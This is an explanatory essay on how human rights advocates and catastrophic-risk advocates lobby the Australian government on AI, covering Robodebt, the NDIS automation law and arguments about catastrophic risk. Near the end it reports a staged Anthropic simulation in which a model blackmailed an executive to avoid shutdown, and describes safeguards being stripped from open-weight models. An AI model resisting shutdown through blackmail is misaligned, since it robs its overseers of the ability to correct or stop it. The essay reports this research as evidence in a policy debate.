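# Human rights advocates and catastrophic-risk advocates in Australian AI policy

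## The two groups and how Australian AI policy is made

Two loose groups of organisations press the Australian government to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Human rights advocates focus on how AI affects people's legal and human rights, especially through systems already in use, such as software that helps a bank refuse a loan. Catastrophic-risk advocates mainly fear that advanced AI could cause mass death, loss of human control or a comparable disaster. The human rights work took shape around 2018, when the Australian Human Rights Commission began a national project on technology. The catastrophic-risk advocates launched their public campaign in 2023. Since then, both groups have written to the same ministers and committees, often about the same proposals, but they differ greatly in resources and standing.

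### Organisations that start from human rights

The Australian Human Rights Commission, established in 1986, is the only one of the five main organisations created by an Act of Parliament. The federal government funds most of its work. Hugh de Kretser, its president since 2024, leads it alongside commissioners who are each responsible for a subject such as race or disability. The Commission can hold inquiries, report to Parliament and try to settle discrimination complaints. It cannot order a company or a department to switch off an AI system, so its role in AI policy is that of an official adviser the government is free to ignore. Its main work on AI was a three-year project under Edward Santow, then Human Rights Commissioner, which ended with a report to Parliament in 2021. According to Mondaq's *Unpacking the Australian Human Rights Commission's recommendations for AI regulation*, Santow's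 team wanted decisions to be regulated if AI materially assists them and they have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person.

iTnews' *Outgoing human rights commissioner takes UTS AI ethics gig* reported that Santow left the Commission that year for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). There he and Nicholas Davis founded the Human Technology Institute, which Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, launched on 18 October 2022. UN Global Compact Network Australia's *Ed Santow* lists Sally Cripps as the institute's third leader. In his launch speech, Santow (2022) recalled his years running a legal centre, the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, and a boy who asked it for help because police kept approaching him.

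The institute's money and expertise come partly from business. UTS (2022) named the accounting firm KPMG Australia, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin and the software company Atlassian as advisory partners, with Microsoft and the philanthropic Minderoo Foundation among the project partners. Some of those partners would have to obey the rules that the institute recommends, but the submissions listed in Human Technology Institute's *Our recent policy submissions* do not appear simply to favour industry. They include calls for stronger privacy law, support for tighter rules on facial recognition and, in June 2026, an objection to automated decisions in the national disability insurance scheme. The institute has no formal power, but it does have access to government. FST's biography of Santow lists him as a member of the government's AI Expert Group, and Mukherjee credits him with helping to develop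 the government's voluntary AI safety standard.

Digital Rights Watch is a charity founded in 2016 that campaigns on privacy, surveillance and freedom online. Lizzie O'Shea, a lawyer and co-founder, has long chaired it. It is a small group that depends on donations and grants and has no statutory role, so it campaigns through submissions (written statements to a government consultation or a parliamentary inquiry), media work and alliances.

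### Organisations that start from catastrophe

Good Ancestors is a small charity, active since at least 2023, that lobbies on pandemics, AI and other national or global threats. It says it puts about 80% of its effort into AI safety. Its chief executive, Greg Sadler, spent 15 years in the Australian public service, where he worked on the COVID-19 response, cyber security and counter-terrorism, and has also been a senior political adviser. He sits on the boards or advisory boards of several charities, including Effective Altruism Australia. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out where money and effort do the most good, and many of its members consider AI catastrophe one of the most important problems to work on.

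Good Ancestors is a small charity. CivicGraph's *Good Ancestors Policy Ltd*, which compiles data from the charity register, lists revenue of $695,000 in 2023, spending of $146,000 and the equivalent of one full-time employee. Donations made up $27,000 of the revenue, and grants probably made up much of the rest. Open Philanthropy, an American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended two grants totalling US$582,000 over two years for the charity's policy work. Good Ancestors also lists the United Kingdom's AI safety institute as a funder, which paid for research on novel AI risks, and in 2025 the charity won a grant from the American programme ACX Grants. All three funders are overseas. This is partly because Australian donors cannot claim a tax deduction for gifts to charities working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing its ability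 to shape its future), according to Good Ancestors' *Donation FAQs*. The charity says it does not want more than half its funding to come from any single donor.

Good Ancestors divides its lobbying into an "inside game" of meetings with officials and politicians and an "outside game" of work with the media and allied groups. By 2025 those groups included churches, unions and animal advocates. The charity reported roughly ten times as many meetings with elected officials as a year earlier, but the figure comes from a fundraising page that gives no baseline, and the charity adds that it cannot share all its evidence of influence. Still, the description fits an organisation led by a former official, though Good Ancestors has no more formal power than Digital Rights Watch.

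Australians for AI Safety is better understood as a campaign than as a separate institution. It began in July 2023 as a website carrying a joint letter asking Husic to recognise catastrophic and existential risks from AI. Good Ancestors was then coordinating submissions to the government's first discussion paper on AI regulation, and Sadler has since acted as spokesperson for both. It makes little sense to count them as independent groups, because no public accounts or list of office-holders distinguish the two.

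The way that first campaign worked also limits what a count of submissions can show. *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023), a post by the organisers on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that about 50 people attended workshops on how to respond. Roughly three-quarters of them said they were likely to make a submission, and about 70% said they would probably not have done so without the workshop. This is normal advocacy that other groups also practise. But one well-run organisation may be behind thirty or forty submissions on a theme, so their number does not measure public opinion as a poll would.

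### People who fit neither group

The division into two camps is a simplification, since some people have concerns that belong to both. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, helped to organise a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, a concern about killing on a large scale. In early 2026 he warned that young people risk being "sacrificed for the profits of big tech", as *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) reports. Seth Lazar, a philosopher long at the Australian National University, writes about both the power that AI systems exercise over people and the safety of advanced AI.

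Letters also make the two groups harder to separate. In May 2025 Australians for AI Safety sent new ministers a letter with hundreds of names, asking for an AI safety institute and an Australian AI Act. EIN Presswire's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025) quotes two of the signatories. Toby Ord is an Oxford researcher known for his work on existential risk, while Terry Flew is a University of Sydney professor whose stated reason was that people will not use AI they do not trust.

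Although individual people keep moving between the two categories, the government has adopted a similar division. In a speech that the law firm Maddocks summarised in July 2026, an assistant minister separated "near-term, everyday harms", such as automated decision-making, from "frontier" risks, such as systems that pursue goals nobody intended.

### Consultations, inquiries and responses

Advocates meet the federal government mainly through three procedures, and the differences matter because none of the three binds anyone.

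In a departmental consultation, officials publish a paper, invite anyone to respond by a deadline, read the submissions and advise the minister, who decides. In September 2024 the Australian Government (2024) gave the public four weeks, until 4 October, to comment on its proposed mandatory guardrails, ten legal duties for "high-risk" AI. Dogan Kosterit (2026), in *From proposed mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan*, counts more than 300 responses, including warnings from industry that the duties would hold back productivity. Fourteen months later the government decided not to go ahead with the guardrails "at this time". It was not obliged to follow the majority of submissions or to report what the majority view was.

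Some of the people who comment on such a paper also advised on it. According to Gradient Institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard*, the department developed the guardrails paper in consultation with the temporary AI Expert Group. Santow served on that group, and his own institute then made a submission about the paper. The government later planned a standing advisory body of AI experts but had scrapped that plan by March 2026.

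One or both Houses of Parliament can set up a parliamentary inquiry by passing a resolution that creates a committee of their members and gives it terms of reference, a list of things to look into. The committee collects submissions, questions witnesses in public and reports with recommendations to the government. Under the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence's *Terms of Reference* (2024), any individual or organisation could make a submission, and the first hearings took place in Canberra and Sydney in May 2024. Unlike a consultation, an inquiry gives advocates a public transcript and politicians from several parties who have to respond to them in person. The first recommendation in the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence's *Final report* (2024) was a dedicated AI law covering the whole economy, but it did not lead to one.

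A government response is the executive's formal answer to such a report. The Senate has long asked for one within three months. The committee finished in November 2024, and the Australian Government (2026) tabled its response about sixteen months later, on 1 April 2026. It grouped the recommendations into seven themes and described existing policy under each, without accepting or rejecting individual recommendations. Ministers had already set out their actual position in the National AI Plan of December 2025, which relies on existing laws. Because a response may say very little, judging whether an inquiry influenced policy requires looking at what ministers did.

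The 2026 inquiry moved much faster. It began as an initiative of the Coalition, the conservative opposition, as Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) note in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, and the Labor government backed it. Both Houses set up the committee on 20 August, with submissions due by 14 September and the final report by 30 November (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*). A petition on the campaign site GetUp complained that the short window suggested the major parties had settled the findings in advance. The dates are the only evidence for this, but such a short deadline favours organisations with staff and a text ready to adapt.

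Ministers' announcements are not legally binding either. On 10 November 2026 the government promised compulsory safety and security duties for companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The law firm Piper Alderman noted in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that no draft legislation came with the promise and that the thresholds were still undecided. The joint committee's final report followed with 46 recommendations, but these do not change current law, as the firm reminded businesses in *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Gadens, another law firm, reported that the government planned to introduce legislation in early 2027.

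Only an Act of Parliament, or a rule made under one, creates a new legal duty. Parliament made a few such changes in these years by amending older statutes. In August 2024 an amendment to the Criminal Code made clear that the offences of sharing sexual material without consent cover images made or altered with AI. From 10 December 2026 the Privacy Act requires organisations to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests. Both changes concern harms that human rights advocates work on. At the end of 2026, duties written for frontier developers were still a proposal.

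The table lists the decisions in order. The government's Office of AI sits in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and is responsible for designing new national AI standards and the law behind them, according to the department's *Office of AI*. EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) is the source for the announcement of the AI Safety Institute, a body to test advanced AI and advise on its risks.

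| Date | Event | Legal effect by December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Human Rights Commission's report on human rights and technology reaches Parliament | Advice only | Mondaq |
| 26 July 2023 | Deadline for submissions on the government's discussion paper about safe and responsible AI | None; consultation | *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* |
| 26 March 2024 | Senate sets up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence | None; inquiry | Australian Government |
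| September 2024 | Government proposes ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI | None; dropped in December 2025 | Dogan Kosterit |
| November 2024 | Senate committee recommends a dedicated AI law | Advice only | Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence |
| 25 November 2025 | Government announces the AI Safety Institute | A new body with no power to punish | EIN Presswire |
| 2 December 2025 | Government releases the National AI Plan | Policy; relies on existing laws | Australian Government |
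| 1 April 2026 | Government responds to the Senate committee | None | Australian Government |
| 15 July 2026 | Office of AI begins work | None yet; legislation planned | Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| 20 August 2026 | Both Houses set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence | None; inquiry | Webb and colleagues |
| 10 November 2026 | Government promises frontier AI rules and a regulator | None yet; no draft law | Piper Alderman |
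| By 2 December 2026 | Joint committee releases its final report | Advice only | Piper Alderman |

### Telling a clash from a parallel demand

With so many submissions on the same few proposals, it is easy to mistake two groups for allies because they ask for similar things, or for enemies because they stress different dangers. Defining three terms helps avoid both mistakes.

Cooperation here means joint letters, shared signatories or citations of each other's work. The May 2025 letter would count if human rights advocates signed it alongside catastrophic-risk advocates, but its long list of professors does not establish that they did.

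Groups make parallel demands when they separately ask for the same thing. When the government announced the AI Safety Institute, Australians for AI Safety issued a press release listing others who had called for one, including Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group. A one-way mention like this shows that both organisations wanted an institute, but not that they worked together to get it.

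A clash is a stated disagreement about the same question, so silence or a difference in emphasis does not count. In the same press release, Alexander Saeri, a University of Queensland researcher who helped run the 2023 campaign, argued that the institute must concentrate on "risks that are likely to cause severe or even catastrophic harm". He also said that AI's other challenges deserve attention. His remark is part of a clash only if a human rights advocate has said that the institute should concentrate on something else.

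The test can only detect what people put on the public record. Good Ancestors says much of the lobbying happens in private meetings, so two organisations could coordinate for years, or undercut each other, without leaving a public trace.

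## Harm to rights: how human rights advocates judge AI

Human rights advocates start with a person affected by an AI system and ask how it harmed her, whether she can find out why, and whether anyone can overturn the result. In Australia, most work of this kind goes back to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (2021), which the Attorney-General tabled that May. According to the Asia Pacific Forum, the report followed two national rounds of consultation and made 38 recommendations. Biometric Update's *Australian commission calls for human rights law to curb AI bias* reported that the Commission was still waiting for a government response almost two years later.

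### The method in the 2021 report

The Commission sought to regulate "AI-informed decision-making" rather than AI as such. The law firm Corrs breaks this term into three elements: a decision or decision-making process, AI that materially assists it, and a legal or similarly significant effect on an individual.

The definition covers the process as well as the outcome, so it applies to a lender that uses gender in a credit assessment even if the applicant gets her loan. The word "materially" excludes trivial uses, such as an official typing up a decision in a word processor that uses AI. The last element comes from the European Union's data protection law, where the standard examples are refusing credit online and screening job applicants.

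The definition rests on what lawyers call technology neutrality, the principle that an organisation should answer for a decision it makes with AI just as it would for one its staff make unaided. This is probably why the Commission did not go as far as the EU, which prohibits, with exceptions, significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes this difference. Australian social security and veterans' law already let computers make some decisions.

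For example, suppose a bank buys software to score loan applicants, and the software marks a woman down because the bank's past lending favoured men. The bank refuses her the loan. The refusal is a decision, the score largely determined it, and losing access to credit is a significant effect, so all three elements are present.

Under the Commission's proposals, the bank would then have to tell her that it used AI. If she sued for sex discrimination, the law would presume the bank was responsible for the decision, whatever tool it had used, unless the bank could show otherwise. A court might order the bank to explain the score. If the bank replied that the software was a "black box", or that the vendor would not release its secrets, the court could hold the missing explanation against the bank (an "adverse inference").

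She would still have no general right to reasons, because Australian law does not require private bodies to give them. People dealing with a government department would be better off. Where the law already entitles them to reasons, the Commission wanted them to get both a plain explanation and a technical one that an expert could check. It also wanted a right to merits review, in which a tribunal considers afresh what the correct decision was, and it wanted the government to stop using any system that could not produce reasons.

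Before switching the system on, the department would also have to complete a human rights impact assessment, a written study of how the system will affect people's rights. The Commission wanted these assessments to be compulsory for government and optional for companies. Officials would consult the public, especially those most likely to be affected, and then determine whether the system complies with Australia's international human rights obligations, whether it automates any part of a decision that calls for discretion, whether a human can properly review the results, and whether legislation authorises and governs it.

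The Commission made an exception to technology neutrality for facial recognition. Until parliaments passed specific laws, it wanted a moratorium on using the technology for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, or wherever the risk to human rights was high, as in policing. Using it to unlock a phone would stay legal. The Commission objected partly because the technology makes errors. It often does worse on women and people from racial minorities, and police overseas have arrested the wrong people because of it. But the Commission also objected to systems that work well, because people who know that cameras can identify them may stay away from a lawful protest. This second objection applies even if nobody uses the technology to make a decision about a particular person.

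### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Robodebt used a computer to compare the income that welfare recipients had reported to Centrelink, the payments agency, with tax office records of their income. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *The Need for Human Rights-centred Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes how the system treated a discrepancy as undeclared income and automatically issued a debt notice.

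Many of the discrepancies were false. Centrelink calculates benefits from fortnightly income, but the tax office had yearly totals, so the scheme spread each total evenly over 26 fortnights. For example, if a student earned $13,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits with no income, averaging would give her $500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she correctly reported nothing. The scheme would therefore count $6,500 of income that she did not have while on benefits, and she would receive a demand to repay some of those benefits.

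Under the Commission's definition, a debt notice is clearly a decision with a legal effect. It is less clear that AI materially assisted the decision, because most people would not call dividing by 26 AI. The Commission's recommendation about reasons covers "automation or artificial intelligence", but its recommendation about impact assessments covers only "artificial intelligence informed" systems. To avoid an assessment, a department could have argued that its arithmetic fell outside the rule. That would be an odd result, given how heavily the Commission relies on Robodebt as a warning, and it suggests that a law based on the report should cover automated decisions whether or not they use AI.

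If officials had done an assessment, it should have found most of the scheme's problems. The scheme threatened the right to social security in article 9 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a treaty that binds Australia. It removed the human check that might have caught a false debt. It also had no proper legal basis, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called it illegal.

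But I would not assume that the assessment would have stopped the scheme.

Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme launched, that its method did not fit the legislation, and the Royal Commission into the scheme found that it went ahead anyway. Officials can ignore an internal assessment just as they ignored that advice. Public consultation would have been harder to ignore, because welfare recipients and their lawyers could have pointed out that casual workers do not earn the same amount every fortnight.

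The right to reasons looks like the better safeguard here. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, urged the department to write clearer letters and give people better information. A letter that explained the averaging would have let anyone with old payslips see the mistake.

The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Most of the $1.8 billion settlement reported by Biometric Update was cancelled or refunded debt, not compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million. Money is a poor measure of some of the harm. Kathleen Madgwick told the Royal Commission that her son Jarrad took his own life hours after he learned of a $2,000 debt.

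The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations in its July 2023 report. One was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions, which is close to the audit of government systems that the Human Rights Commission wanted.

### The 2026 disability insurance law

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for about 775,000 people with disability. In 2026 the government introduced a bill to cut the scheme's projected costs that included a power to automate decisions. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July that computers would be able to make "evaluative determinations". The bill's explanatory memorandum defines these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind.

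Santow, who had led the 2021 project, objected in a LinkedIn post. He argued that the minister could automate decisions that normally depend on human judgement, in an area where people's most basic rights are at stake. He wanted much better safeguards against incorrect or unlawful decisions, and warned that "it will be harder to review an automated NDIS decision".

Santow did not go through the 2021 method item by item, but his objections match it closely. A decision about someone's disability support clearly meets the three-part definition. Of the four questions in an impact assessment, the one about discretion is easy to answer, because the bill's own definition includes exercising a discretion. Santow's warning about review is relevant to another. The question about legal authority has a different answer from the one it had for Robodebt, because Parliament would authorise the automation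 in advance. Lawyers brought Robodebt down largely because it lacked a legal basis, and that argument would be much weaker against this scheme.

In December 2025 the disability agency tried to reassure people by saying that trained staff would always approve plans, according to Dubbo Photo News' *Dubbo mum petitions parliament as AI decision-making looms in NDIS*. The same article cites a Guardian report on an internal briefing that suggested staff would be unable to amend computer-generated plans. If both are true, the promise would mean little, because staff who can only approve a plan are not reviewing it.

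Aged care had already provided an example. From November 2025, the government required the use of a tool that classifies older people for funding, based on data that human assessors collect. iTnews reported that the assessors could not override the tool, that some people whose health had worsened were given less support, and that the department received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a private bill to let humans override the tool, but the lower house had not passed it at the time of the report. Meanwhile, the government asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework for automated decisions across federal agencies.

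The Human Rights Commission also criticised the NDIS bill, but on different grounds. According to Head Topics' *Australia's Human Rights Commission Raises Concerns Over Labor's Disability Laws*, its main concerns were the minister's new powers to cut support, the few ways to challenge those cuts and the lack of targeted consultation with disabled people. It did not single out automation. This is consistent with technology neutrality, because a cut that nobody can challenge is a problem whether a minister or a computer makes it.

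The bill became law despite these objections. SBS News, in *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026), put the planned savings at $37.8 billion over four years and expected the Coalition to support the bill. According to Weisenberger's *Robodebt encore?* (2026), it became law on 20 August 2026, two days after the Senate vote. Weisenberger, whose article is openly hostile to the law, says it removes the right of appeal. Santow had earlier made the narrower claim that the bill would make review harder, and his wording is safer to rely on.

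### What the two organisations asked for in 2023

In submissions dated 26 July, the Commission and Digital Rights Watch both responded to the government's 2023 discussion paper on safe and responsible AI. The department had asked an open question about which risks existing regulation did not cover, so either organisation could have raised catastrophic risks.

The Australian Human Rights Commission made 47 recommendations. It repeated the main proposals of the 2021 report, including the impact assessments, the right to reasons, the moratorium and an AI Safety Commissioner. It also supported both a dedicated AI law and updates to existing laws, and backed in principle the model law on facial recognition that Santow's Human Technology Institute had drafted. Other recommendations dealt with chatbots that give users harmful advice, deepfakes, online disinformation and the use of AI to dismiss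 workers.

The submission does not mention catastrophic or existential risk. It comes closest in a passage on deepfakes, where the Commission worried that fabricated images could distort decisions in a military crisis or be used to justify a violent response. The Commission also raised the right to a healthy environment, citing an estimate that training one large language model emits as much carbon dioxide as 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. Both harms could affect many people, but the Commission did not discuss whether either could lead to mass death.

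The Commission also cared about harms that had not yet happened. About nine of the submission's fifty or so pages are on brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse, a network of virtual worlds. The Commission described experiments in which researchers made mice eat against their will, and asked whether a better version of the technology could manipulate human thoughts. In 2023 that was at least as speculative as some warnings about advanced AI, but it fit the Commission's focus on rights because mind control has an obvious victim and violates an obvious right, freedom of thought.

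Digital Rights Watch rejected existential risk as a priority. Its submission, *Safe and Responsible AI* (2023), urged officials not to let "longtermist hype, fearmongering and speculative fiction" distract them. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The group wanted a federal Human Rights Act, a charter of digital rights, stronger privacy law and a standalone AI law, and had little faith in voluntary codes. In *Submission*, a summary of the document, Floreani (2023) called for a ban on one-to-many facial recognition, which searches for a face among many stored ones. A ban goes further than the Commission's moratorium.

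Yet the same submission contains an argument that catastrophic-risk advocates could use. The government had proposed sorting AI into tiers by expected impact. Digital Rights Watch objected that AI can do harm at "immense speed and scale", in ways that are hard to foresee, and that its behaviour can change with new data. It compared AI with cars, which have safety standards for the vehicle as well as rules for the driver. That reasoning implies that a government should regulate some models before knowing how people will use them.

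The Gradient Institute complained in the same consultation that the government's approach ignored new risks to public safety from frontier models. In *Safe and Responsible AI*, Good Ancestors, then also known as GAP, asked the government to acknowledge catastrophic and existential risks. Digital Rights Watch and Good Ancestors disagreed about what deserved attention, but Digital Rights Watch had already accepted that AI harms can be large and hard to predict.

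### No federal Human Rights Act

One weakness of the rights approach is that Australia has signed the main human rights treaties but has no federal Human Rights Act. A person usually cannot go to court and argue simply that a federal agency breached her treaty rights. She needs an ordinary statute, such as one on discrimination or privacy, that covers her case. Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory have their own human rights Acts, but these are aimed at their own public authorities and give little help against a federal department.

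An impact assessment could therefore find a breach of an international obligation for which nobody has a remedy. In March 2023, the Commission proposed a federal human rights Act. Biometric Update reported that the Act would build rights into public decisions from the start, let the Commission conciliate human rights complaints, and require courts to read other laws consistently with human rights where possible.

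The rule applies only "where possible", so if Parliament clearly authorises a computer to make a decision, a court cannot interpret the law to remove that authority. The proposed Act might have forced a fuller debate about the 2026 disability law and improved how officials use it, but a court could not have struck the law down under that rule.

### Harm without an identifiable victim

The 2021 method is poorly suited to a harm that is unlikely but enormous and spread over a whole population. Suppose a company releases a general-purpose model (one that people can put to many uses), and there is a small chance that it helps someone make a pandemic virus. The release is not an AI-informed decision about an individual. No department is adopting a system, so nobody has to do an impact assessment. No applicant has been refused, so there is nobody to ask for reasons. A court could draw an adverse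 inference only after people had been harmed, when it would be of little use to them.

A hypothetical example shows why the harm is hard to see from one person's position. A one-in-1,000 chance of an event that kills a million Australians amounts to 1,000 deaths on average, which any government would take seriously. But in a country of about 28 million, each person's own chance of dying is only about one in 28,000. Anyone who complained to a tribunal about a risk of that size would struggle to show that it affected them in particular. Robodebt also harmed a very large number of people, but each of them had a letter to show that they were affected.

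The Commission designed the method for decisions about people, so it should not be expected to cover everything. A rights approach can be more precautionary. The Commission's proposed moratorium would halt a technology in advance, partly because of its effect on everyone who might attend a protest. Digital Rights Watch also counts "collective harm" to whole groups, such as racial profiling in predictive policing. Human rights advocates can therefore recognise a harm without a named victim, though both examples involve a known use and a group already exposed to it.

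Human rights law offers a better reply in the right to life. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Australia ratified in 1980, requires states to protect life and not to take it arbitrarily. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said in General Comment 36 (2018) that the duty to protect life covers reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private companies and individuals, and that a state can breach it even if nobody dies. The Committee discussed weapons of mass destruction and climate change under the same article.

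On this view, the government owes a duty to everyone within its jurisdiction, even if no individual can prove that they will be among the dead. If there is good evidence that a model could help cause a pandemic, the state should take reasonable steps, such as requiring tests before its release. This argument doesn't depend on new philosophy or special concern for the far future. The Commission could have made it in 2023, but its submission relied on other rights, such as privacy, freedom of thought and freedom of expression.

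An Australian case shows the limits of this reply. A group of Torres Strait Islanders complained to the Committee that Australia had not protected them from climate change. In 2022 the Committee found that Australia had violated their rights to home and family life and to their culture. A majority did not find a violation of the right to life, partly because there was still time to protect the islands. If rising seas did not meet the standard for people on low-lying islands, a right-to-life complaint about a hypothetical AI-assisted pandemic would probably fail too. The Committee's views also do not bind Australian courts.

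The case does not defeat the argument, because the duty to legislate is broader than what an individual can win in a complaint. But it shows that much depends on whether an AI catastrophe is "reasonably foreseeable", which people dispute. The duty also does not require measures that would impose a disproportionate burden, and the treaty has no formula for weighing a burdensome rule against a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. Someone still has to estimate that probability from technical evidence rather than human rights law.

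The right to life also fits catastrophic risk better than existential risk. It protects the million people who might die in a pandemic, but not people who never come to exist, because they have no rights for a government to violate. Many people who worry about extinction think it would be far worse than the deaths alone, because it would also prevent all the generations that might have followed. The Committee has referred to future generations when discussing climate change, but those are people who will exist and need a habitable planet.

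## Catastrophic risk: the case put to the Australian government

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is, and catastrophic-risk advocates have mostly argued that Australia should act without waiting for one. Their argument is scattered across several documents. Assembled from what they and a sympathetic assistant minister wrote between 2023 and 2026, it has five steps:

1. AI systems are becoming more capable, and quickly.
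2. A capable enough system could help someone commit mass murder, or could escape its developer's control.
3. Some of the resulting harm would be impossible to undo.
4. Governments already pay to prevent disasters that will probably never happen.
5. The Australian government should therefore act on AI before anyone can prove how large the danger is.

Critics mostly question how likely a disaster is and what a country like Australia could do about it. Few dispute that AI is improving.

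### Misuse and loss of control

*Horizon 2* (2025), Good Ancestors' submission to the Department of Home Affairs on the national cyber security strategy, gives examples of rising capability, such as an AI agent that found a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. Its forecasts are less well supported. Good Ancestors wrote that markets expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-like cognitive abilities, within the current term of government. The source is a question about "weakly general" AI, an easier standard, on the forecasting website Metaculus, where forecasters do not bet money.

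The charity gave its fullest account of AI misuse to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry in October 2023. Good Ancestors Policy (2023), as it then called itself, argued that the risk of terrorism depends on intent and capability. Programs against violent extremism try to reduce intent, while gun laws and controls on dangerous chemicals limit capability. AI could undo some of that work by helping people who already want to kill.

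The case relied mainly on evidence from biology and chemistry. In one exercise, students with no science background questioned a chatbot for an hour. It named four potential pandemic pathogens, explained how to make them from synthetic DNA, and listed suppliers unlikely to check orders. In a separate project, a drug-discovery system designed 40,000 lethal molecules in under six hours, including some known chemical weapons. Neither project produced an actual weapon. The student exercise had no comparison group using an ordinary search engine, and growing and spreading a virus takes laboratory skill as well as information.

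By August 2025 Good Ancestors could cite warnings from AI developers. Google had reported that one of its models reached an "early warning threshold" for helping poorly resourced attackers cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had issued similar warnings. These were the companies' own assessments, and OpenAI was acting as a precaution, without firm evidence that its model could help a novice. Still, the warnings roughly fit the timeline that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave a US Senate hearing in July 2023, when he said AI might fill the gaps in an attacker's knowledge within two to three years.

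The history of bioterrorism offers some reassurance. Andrew Leigh, the Assistant Minister for Productivity, reviewed it in a University of Tasmania lecture, available as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He cited a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people in total. Leigh concluded that attackers had the will but lacked the capability, which AI might supply. A sceptic could answer that so few attacks in half a century suggest very few people want to carry them out. Both could be true, but a small number of motivated people is less reassuring if each can do more damage.

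The evidence about loss of control includes ChaosGPT, an automated agent that an anonymous user set up in 2023 to destroy humanity. It looked into nuclear weapons and posted hateful messages on Twitter, but achieved nothing else. Good Ancestors pointed out that it failed because it was not capable enough, not because a regulator or police force stopped it. But ChaosGPT was doing roughly what its creator wanted, so it is an example of misuse rather than loss of control.

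Leigh used a better example in 2026. In a simulation run by Anthropic, a model managing a company's email discovered that an executive was having an affair and that he planned to shut it down that day. The model threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. Given the same scenario, most other leading models chose blackmail most of the time. The result shows that harmful strategic behaviour can appear in models from several companies without anyone asking for it, but because the researchers staged the situation, it does not show how often a model would behave this way in an ordinary office.

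### Harm that nobody can repair

Leigh's lecture also contains the most careful Australian account of why irreversible harm deserves special treatment. He said that he was not advocating any single policy, so the lecture should not be read as a government position. Economists often value the future with a formula like this:

$$W = \mathbb{E}\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,u(c_t)\,S_t\,dt$$

Here $c_t$ is what people consume at time $t$, $u$ converts consumption into wellbeing, and $\rho$ is the rate at which the formula discounts later wellbeing. $S_t$ equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A pandemic that halves consumption for ten years reduces what those years add to the total, after which the economy can recover, whereas extinction reduces what every later year adds to zero.

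Leigh drew on work by the economist Charles Jones, who starts from what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death. In some versions of his model, spending 1% of national income on AI risk every year is worthwhile even if nobody values future generations, who are hard to protect through a right to life.

In a hypothetical example, each Australian would pay $5,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. At the same rate, removing a 1-in-100 chance would be worth $50,000 per person, or $1.4 trillion across 28 million people. This calculation assumes the money removes the whole risk. A program that removed only a hundredth of the risk would still be worth $14 billion, but someone would have to show that it removed even that much.

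Good Ancestors' 2025 submission argues that releasing an AI model can be irreversible in a more ordinary way than extinction. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. The charity cited tests in which such models complied with fewer than about 5% of dangerous requests at first and about 95% after researchers removed the safeguards. Developers cannot recall or repair downloaded copies, so a mistaken release is permanent. This makes the argument easier to defend than one that needs a theory about extinction.

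### Acting before proof

Comparisons with other disasters appear throughout the campaign. Its supporters pointed to Australia's record on nuclear safety and biosecurity, and Leigh pointed to household insurance. In an interview on the day of his lecture, he said that people should think about building the guardrails before the highway (Australian Treasury, 2026). Australians for AI Safety (2024) made the same point to the Senate inquiry in a joint submission from more than 40 experts: "Too often, lessons are learned only after something goes wrong."

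Insurance is an awkward comparison, however, because insurers base their prices on long experience of a risk. Leigh's figure for the annual chance of a house fire, about 1 in 300, rests on such experience, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophe. In comments distributed by Medianet in 2023, Lisa Given, an information scientist at RMIT University, called the risk of extinction from AI "highly speculative".

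The published estimates support her at least on the degree of uncertainty. Leigh cited figures from researchers and industry ranging from zero to above 20%. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about one in ten over the coming century. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Since a change of wording can double the median, the answers reflect judgement more than measurement. Skill in building AI systems also does not make someone good at forecasting what societies will do with them.

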